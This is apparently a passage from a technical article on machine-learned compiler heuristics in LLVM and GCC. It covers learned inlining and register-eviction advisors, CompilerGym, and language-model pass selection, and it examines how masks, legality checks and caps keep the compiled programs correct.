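| Size reduction | 4.95% | 3.74% | 5.94% |
| Parallel compilation jobs | 100 | 488 | 488 |
| Training time | about 12 hours | about 60 hours | about 150 hours |
| Jobs × hours | about 1,200 | about 29,000 | about 73,000 |

Policy gradient beat evolution strategies on a network of the same size, using about 4% as much computation. The deeper network reduced code size the most but needed about 60 times as much computation as policy gradient. An engineer could train a reasonable policy-gradient model on a single 72-thread machine in less than a day.

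These figures are for the application on which the networks trained, so they don't show how well the models work on other code. The engineers therefore tested all three models on Clang, three other Google applications and SPEC 2006, a standard set of benchmark programs. The models also shrank these programs, by up to 7%, and the deeper network usually did best. Four months later, the engineers repeated the test on newer versions of the applications with a newer LLVM. The savings were somewhat smaller, but the models still did better than the old heuristic. In a 2022 post, Trofin and colleagues reported savings of 3 to 7% on software outside the training set.

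Compiling with the model took little extra time or memory. On a large module, inlining took 10% longer, mostly because the compiler had to calculate the model's inputs. Since inlining usually accounts for 10 to 15% of compile time, the whole compilation took about 1% longer. Memory use rose by 0.65%, and the model added 115 KB to Clang, an increase of 0.08%.

### Keeping a bad model manageable

Even a model that never breaks a program can cause trouble if it keeps learning while in use, because the same source code might compile differently from one day to the next. Build systems save time by reusing earlier results, which works best when identical input always gives identical output. In *a practical mechanism for applying Machine Learning for optimization policies in LLVM*, Trofin (2020) therefore proposed doing all training beforehand and shipping the compiler with a fixed model. In the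 released version, the network is ordinary machine code inside the compiler, with fixed weights. Engineers also have to remove the randomness used in training before they ship a model. The compiler then goes through its usual release process with the model included.

Engineers can't fix a model's poor choice by correcting a specific rule, as they could in the old heuristic, because Trofin and colleagues gave up the goal of making the policy understandable to people. The researchers suggest adding the problematic code to the training set and retraining. If that doesn't help, engineers can look for missing inputs or try another training method. For an urgent problem, they can return to an earlier model, use the old heuristic for the affected module, or tell the compiler explicitly which functions to inline.

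Another safeguard limits how much a module can grow. A model might inline far too much in code unlike anything in its training set. The resulting IR would be correct, but every later pass would have more code to process, and compilation could become very slow. The learned advisor therefore keeps a running count of the module's IR instructions. By default, it stops consulting the model for that module once inlining has more than doubled the module's size.

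The final size can still exceed the limit. The advisor checks the size only after each inlining, so one large function can take the module well past the limit, and mandatory inlining continues after the limit is reached. The limit also doesn't ensure that the model chooses well, because a model trained to save space could still nearly double a module's size without triggering it.

LLVM's ordinary inliner lacks an overall limit of this kind. *approaches to the inliner blowing up* (2026), an LLVM forum post, describes how small inlining decisions that each seem fine can together make the code grow exponentially. If 21 functions form a chain in which each calls the next one twice, inlining every call would produce 2<sup>20</sup> copies of the last function, more than a million. The learned advisor's size limit would stop this early, unless the programmer had made the inlining mandatory.

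### Use in production up to 2026

Google has used learned inlining in its products for several years. *Magellan*, a 2025 talk by Chen, Novikov and colleagues that preceded their paper of the same name, lists Chrome on mobile devices, the Fuchsia operating system and the Google Search app for Android. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, turns on the learned inliner by default for Android builds made on Linux. Flutter, Google's app toolkit, has published instructions for building its engine with a custom-trained model.

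The best recent measurements come from Chen and colleagues, who tested the model Google was using in 2025. Engineers had trained it about two years earlier with evolution strategies on a large collection of Google's code, then refined it by imitation learning on a relevant program. It made more than ten production programs 8.52% smaller on average than LLVM's standard heuristic did. This figure isn't directly comparable with those from 2021, because the programs differed. Still, the result shows that a model can remain useful for about two years without retraining, at least on Google's own software.

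The same researchers also used a language model to write new inlining rules in C++, repeatedly compiling a program and keeping the more successful rules. The best rules reduced size by 8.79% on average, slightly more than the network did, and took 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for the hand-written heuristic. The new rules strongly favour inlining functions with only one caller, which lets the compiler delete the original, as in the 20-byte saving above. Engineers can also read and edit these rules, unlike the network's weights.

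Chen and colleagues say that the compiler's output is always correct with any such rules, because LLVM checks legality first. This argument works for an early version of their system, in which the rules received the same 38 numbers as a network. In a later version, which produced the best rules, the rules received the call itself and could use any of LLVM's internal functions, some of which can change the program. The legality check alone therefore doesn't make the rules a confined policy, and someone also has to check that they only read the program.

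#### The difficulty of optimizing for speed

A model trained to save space can make a program slower. Chromium's *experiment: disable ML inliner on high-end builds* switched off the learned inliner in versions for more powerful devices, and the browser's score on Speedometer 2.0, a test of web-app performance, improved by about 2%. Chromium's older build settings limited the learned inliner to builds optimized for size, but newer settings don't include this condition. LLVM has since added an option to use the model only for calls inside functions that rarely run and the old heuristic for all other calls.

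Training a model directly for speed is harder than training it for size. Engineers can measure size by compiling a program, but to measure speed they also have to run it, and the results vary. Small benchmarks are easier to run but often behave differently from large applications. The lecture slides *LLVM MLGO* add that the compiler's record of how often each part of a program runs becomes less accurate after inlining, and that the processor's internal workings make it hard to predict how long code will take.

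Researchers can avoid these measurements by training a second model to estimate speed. A Huawei researcher who presented at an LLVM (2022) panel used such a model to supply the rewards for an inliner called MLGOPerf, which allowed more than a million training steps in a few days. But according to Chen and colleagues, researchers had so far shown neural networks beating LLVM's speed heuristic only on small benchmarks. Their own search for C++ rules made Clang 0.61% faster, after earlier attempts, including one that ran for about a week, had failed to beat the standard heuristic.

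#### Getting the model into ordinary compilers

Most Clang users don't use the learned inliner, because LLVM leaves it off by default and building a compiler that contains a model has traditionally required parts of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. The forum post *[RFC] MLGO: Open evaluation and new onboarding doc on LLVM*, which summarizes a developer meeting, calls for an easily accessible benchmark for comparing models fairly. The developers also wanted an alternative to TensorFlow for training, but decided to get a working benchmark first.

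LLVM's developers have been working to remove the TensorFlow requirement. In *Add TOSA -> EmitC tests for MLGO mock models*, Ghiban (July 2026) proposed tests for a method that translates a model into C++ with LLVM's own tools. Mandalapu's patches in *Implement `execle`* (2026) would let one compiler contain several models and let users select one with a flag, although the standard heuristic would remain the default.

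With this method, the weights are still part of the compiler's code, so changing them means rebuilding the compiler. In *mlgo AOT*, Mircea Trofin suggests storing them in a separate file that the compiler could load when it starts. LLVM could then ship with a reasonably good network design, and people could use evolution strategies to train it for their own programs without any particular machine-learning software. A bad weights file could lead to poor inlining, but the legality checks would still apply. But users would have to track the weights file as well as the compiler version to get repeatable builds.

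## Register allocation: choosing among legal candidates

An inlining model makes the same yes-or-no decision at every call. In register allocation, the options change from one decision to the next because every value the compiler puts in a register limits what it can do with the others. The model therefore picks from a new list each time, and it could return a position on it that isn't legal.

*[RFC] MLGO Regalloc* (Brevdo, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposes a learned policy to choose which live range LLVM's greedy allocator evicts when a value needs a register and none is free. Conventional code still handles splitting and spilling.

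### The eviction advisor

In the current source code, LLVM's *MLRegAllocEvictAdvisor.cpp*, an eviction decision works as follows:

1. Conventional code lists the registers that the value could use, up to 32 by default.
2. For each register, it finds the live ranges that are in the way and checks whether the allocator may evict all of them. If so, the register's entry in the mask is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
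3. The value itself takes the last position on the list. Picking it means evicting nothing, and the allocator then tries to split or spill the value.
4. If every register has a mask entry of 0, the advisor returns without running the model.
5. Otherwise the model returns a position. If it is a register's position, the allocator evicts the live ranges there and gives the register to the value.

A register gets a 0 if, for example, the rules for calling functions reserve it at that point, or if the allocator has already finished with a range that occupies it. The value's own position gets a 0 when the allocator can't spill the value, as with the very short ranges that spilling creates between a load from memory and the instruction that needs the loaded value.

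The model receives 20 numbers, including the mask, for each of the 33 positions, and one number for how much of the queue is left. That makes 661 numbers per decision, compared with 11 for the first inlining model. The 20 numbers include how often the program reads and writes each value, how long its live range is, and the spill weight that the hand-written heuristic uses.

### An example with three registers

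The loop from the first section needs four values at once:

```c
t = a * b;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)  s = s * i + 1;
return s + t;
```

Suppose a machine has three registers, R1 to R3, which hold `t`, `n` and `s`, and the allocator now has to place `i`. It hasn't evicted anything yet, so the mask permits all four options. The best choice is to evict `t`, because the loop doesn't use it. The allocator gives R1 to `i` and puts `t` back in the queue.

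When `t` comes up again, evicting `i` would only undo the previous step. LLVM prevents this with cascade numbers. When one range evicts another, both end up with the same number, a new one if the evicting range had none. A range can normally evict only ranges with a lower number or no number. Since `i` and `t` both have the number 1, R1 now has a 0 in the mask. A good model picks `t` itself, and the allocator can keep `t` in memory during the loop.

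A bad model might evict `n` instead, and then `s`:

| Value to place | R1 | R2 | R3 | The value itself | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i` | `t`: 1 | `n`: 1 | `s`: 1 | 1 | evict `t` |
| `t` | `i`: 0 | `n`: 1 | `s`: 1 | 1 | evict `n` |
| `n` | `i`: 0 | `t`: 0 | `s`: 1 | 1 | evict `s` |
| `s` | `i`: 0 | `t`: 0 | `n`: 0 | – | model doesn't run |

By the fourth decision, every register holds a range with the number 1, so the allocator has to split or spill `s`, which the loop uses in every iteration. The program still computes the right answer, but it may run more slowly.

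### Who enforces the mask

The eviction advisor relies on the model to always return a position whose mask entry is 1, which a comment in the advisor's source code describes as a "contract". The advisor checks this with an assertion, a test that stops the compiler if a condition is false. By contrast, the inlining advisor converts any integer to a yes or a no, and Cobalt drops illegal choices from the answer.

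The compilers people use are usually built without assertions. *Building LLVM with CMake* recommends Release builds for users of LLVM and Clang, and these have assertions off by default. The guide adds that assertions typically slow the compiler down and that whoever builds it can turn them on. Without them, nothing in the advisor checks the model's answer.

What would happen then depends on how the model breaks the contract:

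- If it picks a register with a 0 in the mask, the advisor finds the number 0 in its list, which LLVM uses for "no register". The allocator would treat this as a decision to evict nothing, and the program might be slower.
- If the allocator can't spill the value, it needs an eviction. Without one, compilation can fail.
- If the model returns a number outside the list, such as 500, the advisor reads whatever happens to be in memory there and treats it as a register. The compiler might crash. At worst, it might put the value in a register that is already in use, which would be a miscompilation.

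A network that scores 33 positions and returns the highest-scoring one can't return 500, so this last case would require a damaged model or a mistake in connecting the model to the compiler. But the guarantee is meant to hold for every policy, and the selection premise depends partly on the model working as expected. An ordinary `if` statement that runs in every build would fix this. The advisor already keeps a copy of the hand-written policy, which it could use whenever the model's output is illegal.

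LLVM does enforce another limit in every build. The compiler stops with an error if a function needs a longer list of registers than the model can accept. An older version of the file lacked this check too.

A model has broken the contract at least once, though not in production. LLVM's developers test with a simple generated model that should always return the first position with a 1 in the mask. In July 2022, *[mlgo] Simplify autogenerated regalloc model* (aidengrossman, 2022) reported that this model sometimes returned 0 instead, which triggered the assertion.

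The mask can also be wrong. When a list had fewer than 32 registers, the advisor treated the unused positions at the end as valid choices. Such lists are common, since 64-bit PC processors traditionally have only 16 general-purpose registers. Another assertion exposed the bug, which Trofin (2022) corrected in *[mlgo][regalloc] Fix register masking*.

The learned advisor also has its own copy of the legality checks. According to a code comment, these checks are the same as those in the hand-written advisor, and sharing one set might make the code more complex. Both inlining policies rely on a single check, but in register allocation a developer who changes the rules in one advisor has to remember to change them in the other.

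### Keeping evictions from running on

Cascade numbers limit how often the allocator can evict a range. A normal eviction raises the evicted range's number, so if the allocator has given out *k* numbers, it can evict any one range this way at most *k* times. In a function with thousands of live ranges, that could still allow a huge number of evictions. Urgent evictions may ignore the numbers, for example when a value that the allocator can't spill takes a register from one that it can.

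The hand-written policy also normally evicts a range only in favour of one with a higher spill weight. The rule is meant to produce fast code, but it makes it harder for two ranges to keep evicting each other as well, and a learned policy doesn't have to follow it.

Brevdo and colleagues listed "timeliness" among the properties that the learned policy would preserve. Three years later, a newly deployed model kept evicting ranges back and forth, which used a lot of compile time. In December 2024, Grossman's *[MLGO] Add Threshold to Prevent Pathological Compile Time Cases* added a cap as a stopgap. Once a range's cascade number reached 20, the advisor masked the register that held it.

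The cap needed three corrections in under three months. The first came after four days, because some programs no longer compiled. The cap had blocked urgent evictions, leaving the allocator with no register for a value it couldn't spill. *[MLGO] Do not include urgent LRs in max cascade calculation* (Grossman, 2024) exempted urgent evictions from the cap.

A bug report titled *Infinite loop in MLGO regalloc advisor* appeared in January 2025. The advisor's eviction cap relied on cascade numbers, but a range evicted only once can get a high number if the range that evicts it has one. The advisor could therefore mask every register and leave the value itself as the only choice, even though the allocator had rarely evicted the ranges in those registers. LLVM's fix, *[MLGO] Count LR Evictions Rather than Relying on Cascade*, made the advisor count actual evictions.

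This new count was incomplete. The advisor was also supposed to add 1 to a value's count whenever the model picked the value itself. Simplified, the code looked like this:

```text
if the model picked the value itself:
    return "no register"

if the model picked the value itself:
    add 1 to the value's count
else:
    add 1 to the count of each evicted range
```

The function returned before reaching the second test, so the line that counted these cases never ran. A value could therefore have a count of zero even after the model had denied it a register many times. *[MLGO] Properly Handle Counting Evictions of Candidates* (Grossman, 2025) fixed this in March 2025 (issue 129841) by moving the count ahead of the `return`.

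By default, the advisor now masks a register if it holds a range that the allocator has already evicted more than 100 times. The termination premise requires that allocation always end, but the cap alone doesn't prove this because urgent evictions are still exempt.

These errors reportedly caused slow or failed compilations, not wrong programs. But most of them were in conventional code that engineers had added to control the model, so that code still had to be correct even though the model was confined. That code is also hard to test. The January fix had no test case because the problem appeared only in very large functions after optimization across several source files, and a test that reproduced it would have been fragile.

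The assertions themselves can be wrong. LLVM's *[RegAlloc] consider urgent evict in evictInterference* corrected an assertion meant to catch illegal evictions in the allocator. The assertion did not allow for some urgent evictions, so it crashed the compiler on programs that needed many registers and contained hand-written assembly code.

### RL4ReAl: learning most of the allocator

MLGO's model makes only one of the allocator's decisions, while *RL4ReAl* uses four models, called agents, to make most of them. The first agent picks the next value, and the second chooses whether to split its live range or try to assign it a register. The third picks where to split, and the fourth picks the register.

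The researchers defined three constraints on the register that a value *v* may get:

- **Type.** The register must be of the right kind, such as a 32-bit general-purpose register.
- **Congruence.** Some registers overlap. On PC processors, `al`, `ax`, `eax` and `rax` are all parts of the same physical register, so two values that the program needs at the same time can't use any two of them.
- **Interference.** The register must not belong to a neighbour of *v* in the interference graph, the graph that joins values needed at the same time.

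The legal registers are those that meet all three constraints:

χ(*v*) = χ<sub>type</sub>(*v*) ∩ χ<sub>congruence</sub>(*v*) ∩ χ<sub>interference</sub>(*v*).

The fourth agent can pick only from χ(*v*), and it must spill *v* if this set is empty. The first agent can pick only values that still need a register. The second can choose to split a value only if the program refers to it at least twice. The third picks one of the points where the program uses the value, and conventional code then inserts the instructions that copy the value from one part of its live range to the next.

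RL4ReAl doesn't evict values, so the order in which it handles them matters more. In the three-register example, the first agent should pick `i`, `n` and `s` before `t`. χ(`t`) is then empty when the agent reaches `t`, so `t`, which the loop doesn't use, goes to memory.

#### Benchmark results

The researchers tested RL4ReAl on programs from the SPEC 2006 and 2017 benchmark sets. They trained one version with a reward for each step, and another with an extra reward for functions that LLVM estimated would run at least as fast as with the greedy allocator. The table shows the average running time saved per program compared with LLVM's simpler "basic" allocator:

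| Allocator | Intel x86 (18 programs) | 64-bit ARM (16 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM greedy | 21.7 s | 19.1 s |
| RL4ReAl, step rewards only | 18.7 s | – |
| RL4ReAl, with the extra reward | 16.5 s | 18.4 s |

On the Intel processor, the programs took between about 180 and 480 seconds with the basic allocator. One RL4ReAl version beat the greedy allocator on five of the 18 programs, and the other beat it on six. Most of the other results were within 1% of the greedy allocator's. When the researchers used the extra reward, `hmmer` ran about 38 seconds slower than with the basic allocator. Retraining the model on `hmmer`'s most heavily used functions made the program about 10 seconds faster.

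Matching an allocator that engineers have tuned for years is a good result for an automatically trained system. But the agents handled only functions whose interference graphs had 120 to 500 nodes, and the greedy allocator handled the rest, so the results don't show how well the agents would do on a whole program.

The 18 Intel programs were the ones that worked out of an initial 26. Four failed to compile and four failed when they ran. The researchers attribute these failures to "engineering and integration issues". A program that compiles and then fails may have been miscompiled, even though the constraints are supposed to prevent this. Even correct constraints can't prevent miscompilation if there is a bug in the code that implements them or applies the agents' choices.

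That code includes the connection between the compiler and the agents, which run separately in Python and send back the complete register assignment at the end. The researchers present RL4ReAl's lack of a correction phase as an advantage over an earlier neural network, which proposed an assignment and left a later step to repair the conflicts. Still, if the assignments themselves caused the run-time failures, a check on every finished allocation, like the one in the verified C compiler CompCert, could have turned those failures into compile-time errors.

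### Masks and penalties in training

RL4ReAl masks illegal registers, so they are never among the options. Spilling a value *v* is legal but penalized with a reward of −*M*(*v*), where *M*(*v*) is the value's spill weight, while assigning it a register gives a reward of +*M*(*v*). The fourth agent can't choose between these two outcomes, because it spills only when no register is left. But the first agent receives the same reward, so it can learn to pick important values while registers are still available.

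A designer could also use a penalty for illegal choices and let the model learn to avoid them. To see the difference, suppose that a network gives each option *a* a score *z*<sub>*a*</sub>, and that *m*<sub>*a*</sub> is the option's mask entry, 0 or 1. A standard way to turn the scores into probabilities is

π(*a*) = *m*<sub>*a*</sub> e<sup>*z*<sub>*a*</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *m*<sub>*b*</sub> e<sup>*z*<sub>*b*</sub></sup>.

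Here is the second decision from the example, where the allocator has to place `t`, with invented scores:

| Option | Score | Mask | Probability without the mask | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evict `i` | 3 | 0 | 68% | 0% |
| Evict `n` | 0 | 1 | 3% | 11% |
| Evict `s` | 0 | 1 | 3% | 11% |
| Pick `t` itself | 2 | 1 | 25% | 79% |

The mask makes the probability of evicting `i` exactly zero, even in an untrained network. If illegal choices were penalized instead, the network would have to try evicting `i` during training and gradually learn to score it lower. If the score fell from 3 to −5, the probability would still be about 0.07%. A finished model normally takes the option with the highest score, so it would make fewer illegal choices than this suggests, but an illegal option could still score highest in unfamiliar code.

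A penalty also takes training time to teach the network rules that are already built into the compiler. If the penalty is too small, the network may learn to break a rule when the gain is larger.

Masking has a drawback of its own. In policy-gradient training, the size of the correction to an option's score depends on

∂ log π(*a*) / ∂*z*<sub>*b*</sub> = [*a* = *b*] − π(*b*),

where the bracket is 1 if *b* is the option that the model picked and 0 otherwise. For a masked option, both terms are zero. Training therefore never directly corrects the score of 3 for evicting `i`, and without the mask, the trained network would probably choose that option. A network trained with a mask needs the same mask in use, and the compiler has to enforce it if the guarantee is to cover every model.

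### Gains in production

Brevdo and colleagues reported in November 2021 that learned eviction let selected Google datacenter applications handle 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second. Google already compiled these applications using optimization across source files and measurements of how often each part of the code runs, so this gain was additional. In July 2022, Trofin and colleagues reported the same range for a set of large datacenter applications and said the improvement had lasted for months after deployment. The model they had trained on one large software package also worked on other programs.

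These percentages are much smaller than the size reductions from learned inlining, but a 1% improvement lets a service that needs 10,000 servers handle the same load with about 100 fewer.

Training for speed was practical here because engineers could calculate the reward without timing each program. They rewarded the model for avoiding extra loads and stores, and the compiler can estimate how much these slow the program by looking at the code and how often each part is likely to run. Engineers were still deploying new eviction models three years after the original proposal, as the December 2024 problem with repeated evictions shows.

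## Choosing passes, flags and schedules

The inlining model outputs yes or no, and the eviction model picks from at most 33 positions. In the broadest version of the design, a model produces a whole optimization plan, which may involve choosing which passes run and in what order, setting hundreds of compiler options, or deciding how to restructure a group of nested loops. The model still picks from a fixed set of choices and conventional code still performs each step, but these choices can be combined into an enormous number of plans.

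### CompilerGym

In 2021, researchers at Facebook released CompilerGym, a Python library that presents compiler decisions in the format reinforcement-learning researchers already used for games. Cummins, Wasti and colleagues (2021), in *CompilerGym*, describe an interaction loop that works roughly like this:

```text
load a program and describe it to the agent
repeat:
    the agent picks an action
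    the compiler performs the action
    the agent receives a new description and a reward
save the program
```

The agent can be a trained model, a search procedure or a hand-written rule. The program description can be a short list of counts, such as the number of branches, or a graph of the whole program. The reward measures how much the last action improved the program.

The compiler runs in a separate process from the agent, mainly so that the agent can keep running if the compiler crashes. The separation also supports the selection premise, because a memory error in the agent can't overwrite the program being compiled.

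CompilerGym includes three environments:

- **LLVM passes.** Each action runs one of 124 passes. There is no limit on the number of steps, so the user has to decide when to stop. With 45 steps, there are already about 10<sup>94</sup> possible sequences.
- **GCC options.** For GCC 11.2, the agent can set 502 options, which gives about 10<sup>4461</sup> combinations. They include 242 flags that turn optimizations on or off and 260 adjustable parameters, such as inlining thresholds. The reward is based on the size of the compiled code.
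- **Loop nests.** The agent moves a cursor through nested loops that run on a graphics processor (GPU). It can change the size of a loop or spread its iterations across parallel threads. The reward is the number of arithmetic operations per second.

The third environment is an example of conventional code keeping a choice safe. If the agent divides ten elements into groups of four, the compiler adds code to handle the two left over.

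#### Results from search

Cummins and colleagues first tried search methods that learn nothing from other programs. Each method had an hour to find a good sequence of LLVM passes for each of 23 programs. The table compares the average results with LLVM's own settings, `-Oz` for size and `-O3` for speed. Numbers above 1 are improvements:

| Search method | IR size | Machine-code size | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
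| Greedy | 1.053 | 1.267 | 1.059 |
| LaMCTS | 1.051 | 1.273 | 1.053 |
| Nevergrad | 1.083 | 1.318 | 1.093 |
| OpenTuner | 1.060 | 1.102 | 0.822 |
| Random | 1.048 | 1.278 | 1.078 |

Random search beat greedy search, which always takes the step with the best immediate reward, on two of the three measures. It also did well on GCC's options, scoring 1.21 against GCC's size setting, `-Os`, after 1,000 compilations per program. A genetic algorithm scored 1.27, and a method that makes small changes and keeps the improvements scored 1.04. In the loop environment, a simple search found code for adding two arrays that reached 73.5% of the GPU's theoretical peak and matched the performance of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

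These searches show that better plans exist, but few people would wait an hour for each program to compile.

#### Poor transfer to other programs

A trained model could avoid the search by predicting a good sequence straight away. Cummins and colleagues trained agents with four reinforcement-learning algorithms, using 100,000 practice runs on programs from Csmith, which generates random C code. The agents chose 45 steps from a reduced list of 42 passes, and their reward was based on the number of IR instructions. The best agent on new Csmith programs used PPO, the algorithm that the MLGO engineers also used for inlining. Its scores varied widely on other code:

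| Test programs | PPO score relative to `-Oz` |
|---|---|
| Csmith | 1.245 |
| CHStone benchmarks | 1.014 |
| MiBench benchmarks | 1.000 |
| Linux kernel | 0.995 |
| cBench benchmarks | 0.964 |
| TensorFlow | 0.933 |
| Solutions to programming exercises | 0.801 |
| llvm-stress (randomly generated IR) | 0.097 |

Two of the agents trained with the other three algorithms beat `-Oz` on Csmith programs, but none beat it on any other set. A PPO agent trained on real code from GitHub also generalized poorly, scoring 0.981 on other GitHub code but 0.567 on Csmith programs.

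MLGO's inlining models transferred much better. This is probably in part because they replaced a single heuristic and kept the rest of LLVM's tuned pass order, whereas these agents had to replace the whole order. Still, even the agent that scored 0.097 produces correct programs if every action is sound.

### Checking the list of actions

At least two of the 124 passes on CompilerGym's list of LLVM actions can break ordinary programs, although its *LLVM Environment Reference* describes these actions as "semantics-preserving".

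The first is `-loweratomic`, which replaces atomic operations with ordinary ones. An atomic operation finishes without interference from other threads. If two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that holds 5, atomic additions always leave it at 7, but with ordinary additions both threads can read 5 and write 6, losing one addition. According to a comment in LLVM's *LowerAtomicPass.cpp*, the pass is for "a known non-preemptible environment", where no other thread can interrupt the code.

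The second is `-lowerinvoke`, which removes a program's ability to catch exceptions, the signals that C++ programs use to report errors. According to LLVM's *LowerInvoke.cpp*, the pass is for code generators that don't support the usual way of handling exceptions, and it turns exception-handling blocks into dead code. A program that normally catches the error from a damaged file and asks the user for another file may crash instead after this pass.

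Each of the two passes is correct under a condition that CompilerGym's action list leaves out, so the soundness premise fails for programs that don't meet that condition. Engineers could fix this by removing both passes or by adding a mask that allows each one only when conventional code has established its condition.

Cummins and colleagues removed one pass, `-gvn-sink`, after replaying saved results. The pass sorted parts of the program by memory address, which varies between runs, so the same choices could produce different output.

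#### `-Ofast` and floating-point arithmetic

GCC's option list has a similar problem. One of the optimization levels the agent can choose, `-Ofast`, turns on `-ffast-math`, a group of options that relax the rules for floating-point arithmetic. Floating-point numbers represent fractions with limited precision, so computers often have to round them, and the order of operations can affect the result.

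GCC's *Options That Control Optimization* gives the expression `(x + 2**52) - 2**52`, where `2**52` means 2<sup>52</sup>. In ordinary mathematics, this always equals *x*. But between 2<sup>52</sup> and 2<sup>53</sup>, a standard 64-bit floating-point number can represent only whole numbers. If *x* is 3.7, the computer therefore calculates:

```text
as written:    (3.7 + 2^52) - 2^52  =  (2^52 + 4) - 2^52  =  4
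regrouped:     3.7 + (2^52 - 2^52)  =  3.7 + 0            =  3.7
```

Programmers can use this expression to round a number to the nearest integer. `-fassociative-math`, one of the options in the group, lets the compiler regroup the operations, which removes the rounding. According to GCC's documentation, this violates the C and C++ standards because it can change the result.

Another option, `-ffinite-math-only`, lets the compiler assume that no value is infinite or "not a number", the special value that results from calculations such as 0/0. The compiler may then delete a program's tests for such values, and the program may use a meaningless result.

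`-Ofast` also relaxes a rule about memory that programs with several threads rely on. It lets the compiler write a value back to memory where the original program would have written nothing:

```c
if (found) result = 1;           /* original */
result = found ? 1 : result;     /* permitted with -Ofast */
```

When `found` is false, the second version reads `result` and writes the same value back. If another thread changes `result` to 7 between the read and the write, the write replaces the 7 with the old value.

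The effects can spread beyond the file being compiled. *-Ofast and -ffast-math non-local effects* explains that when GCC links a program with either option, it can add code that changes the processor's floating-point settings at startup. The new settings also apply to parts of the program that GCC compiled without either option.

Removing `-Ofast` from the list would probably not be enough, because *Optimizations enabled by -ffast-math (2021)* notes that users of GCC 11 can turn on most of the relaxations individually. CompilerGym gets its options automatically from GCC's help text. GCC also has options that no optimization level turns on, and according to the documentation, some are experimental and may produce broken code.

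#### Who agrees to the looser rules

A programmer who chooses `-Ofast` accepts these risks in exchange for speed. The option enlarges *B*(source, *x*), the set of behaviours the compiler may produce for input *x*. When a model picks `-Ofast`, it loosens the requirements on the output, and the programmer may never have agreed to that.

Training won't necessarily teach the model to avoid options that change a program's output. In the GCC environment, the reward depends only on size, so an option that saves ten bytes earns a reward even if it makes the output wrong. CompilerGym offers separate checks for wrong output, but only for programs it can run.

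A confined policy is only as safe as its list of actions. Generating the list automatically saves work, but the list may include options meant for special machines, debugging or users who knowingly accept different results. Before a model can choose from the list, someone has to decide which options are safe for every program and which are safe only under certain conditions.

### What a long sequence adds

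A sequence of steps preserves a program's meaning if every step does, however long the sequence is. But a single unsound step can make the final program wrong. If step 20 of 45 changes what the program does, the remaining 25 steps only preserve the changed behavior.

The risk grows with length. Suppose an agent picks passes at random from CompilerGym's 124, and only `-loweratomic` and `-lowerinvoke` are unsafe. The chance that a sequence of *K* steps includes at least one of them is

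1 − (122/124)<sup>*K*</sup>.

The chance of picking at least one unsafe pass at random is about 52% over 45 steps and over 99.99% over 1,000 steps, the length of the random run in CompilerGym's introductory example. The chance of a wrong program is lower, because these passes do no harm to a program without atomic operations or exceptions. A trained agent doesn't pick at random, so it could use unsafe passes more or less often.

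Long sequences of passes are also more likely to trigger compiler bugs. LLVM's developers and users constantly test the standard order of passes, but a model can produce an order that nobody has tried, and a pass may then receive IR in a form its developers didn't expect. If each step had a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a bug, a sequence of 107 steps would trigger one in about 1 of every 900 compilations.

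A list of passes is easy to replay. If the final program is wrong, an engineer can run the first half of the list and test the result, then search whichever half contains the first bad step in the same way. For 107 steps, this usually takes about seven tests.

### Language models that pick passes

The agents in CompilerGym pick one pass at a time. A language model can write a whole list at once, but the list could include something that isn't an available pass.

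#### ECCO

*ECCO* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a genetic algorithm. The model receives 56 numbers that describe a program and writes an explanation followed by a list of passes. The genetic algorithm then repeatedly changes the list and keeps the better versions.

To produce training examples, the researchers used an existing search method to find good pass sequences, then removed every pass that didn't help. This shortened the average sequence from 18.5 passes to 4.5. Another language model used measurements taken after each step to write explanations of why the remaining passes worked.

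The model's list influences the later search without restricting it. When the genetic algorithm adds a pass *p*, it chooses it with probability

ε / |*V*| + (1 − ε) *w*<sub>*p*</sub> *E*<sub>*p*</sub> / *Z*.

|*V*| is the number of passes in the vocabulary, *w*<sub>*p*</sub> is how strongly the model's list favours that type of pass, and *E*<sub>*p*</sub> is how much the pass helped the training programs on average. *Z* scales the second part so that the probabilities add up to 1. The constant ε sets how often the algorithm ignores the model's list.

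The first term gives every pass some chance of being included, so the search can recover from a poor suggestion. It also means the search would eventually include an unsafe pass if the vocabulary contained one, even if the model had learned to avoid it. With a vocabulary of 100 passes and ε at 0.1, each pass has at least a 0.1% chance of being chosen every time the algorithm adds one.

ECCO reduced processor cycles by 24.44% on average compared with `-O3` in LLVM 10. The best conventional search method in the comparison achieved 23.70%, and a genetic algorithm without the language model achieved 22.14%. By itself, the largest version of the model, with 7 billion parameters, achieved 5.04% with one attempt and 19.43% with the best of 32 attempts. Much of ECCO's performance therefore seems to come from the search.

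These figures are estimates from llvm-mca, a tool that predicts how quickly a processor will execute machine code. It doesn't run the program, so it can't show whether the output is right, and a faster but wrong program would score well.

#### AutoPass and invented pass names

Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPass*, use existing language models without any further training. AutoPass starts from the standard `-O3` sequence and divides the work among four agents:

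1. One agent identifies the functions that probably matter most for speed.
2. Another examines their IR and LLVM's own reports on optimizations that it made or missed.
3. A third edits the pass sequence and its parameters.
4. The last compiles and times the result, then suggests what to change in the next round.

AutoPass's third agent can choose from 74 passes and write sequences of up to 107 passes. It sometimes invents a pass name, such as `slp-vector` for `slp-vectorizer`. Conventional code replaces an invented name with the most similar one from the `-O3` set. It also repairs missing brackets, then checks that every edited pass is in that set and that the parameters are within their permitted ranges. LLVM must then compile the program and verify the result. If any check fails, AutoPass rejects the sequence before timing it and tells the agent to try again.

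The repair can substitute the wrong pass. If a model outputs just `vectorizer`, for example, the name could refer to `slp-vectorizer`, which combines similar nearby operations, or `loop-vectorize`, which combines iterations of a loop. The wrong choice could slow the program down, but it would still be a pass from the permitted list.

AutoPass also has a safer list of passes than CompilerGym. LLVM already runs the passes in the `-O3` set on ordinary programs, and this set doesn't include `-loweratomic` or `-lowerinvoke`. The order and parameters can still be new, and LLVM's verifier only checks that the IR is well formed, not that the program still has its original meaning.

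With three rounds per program, AutoPass made 64 test programs run on average 1.043 times as fast as with `-O3` on a PC processor and 1.117 times as fast on an ARM processor. If no pass sequence beat `-O3`, it returned the `-O3` version. Without this fallback, 6 of the 31 cBench programs ran slower than with `-O3` on the PC processor, and the worst ran at 78% of its `-O3` speed.

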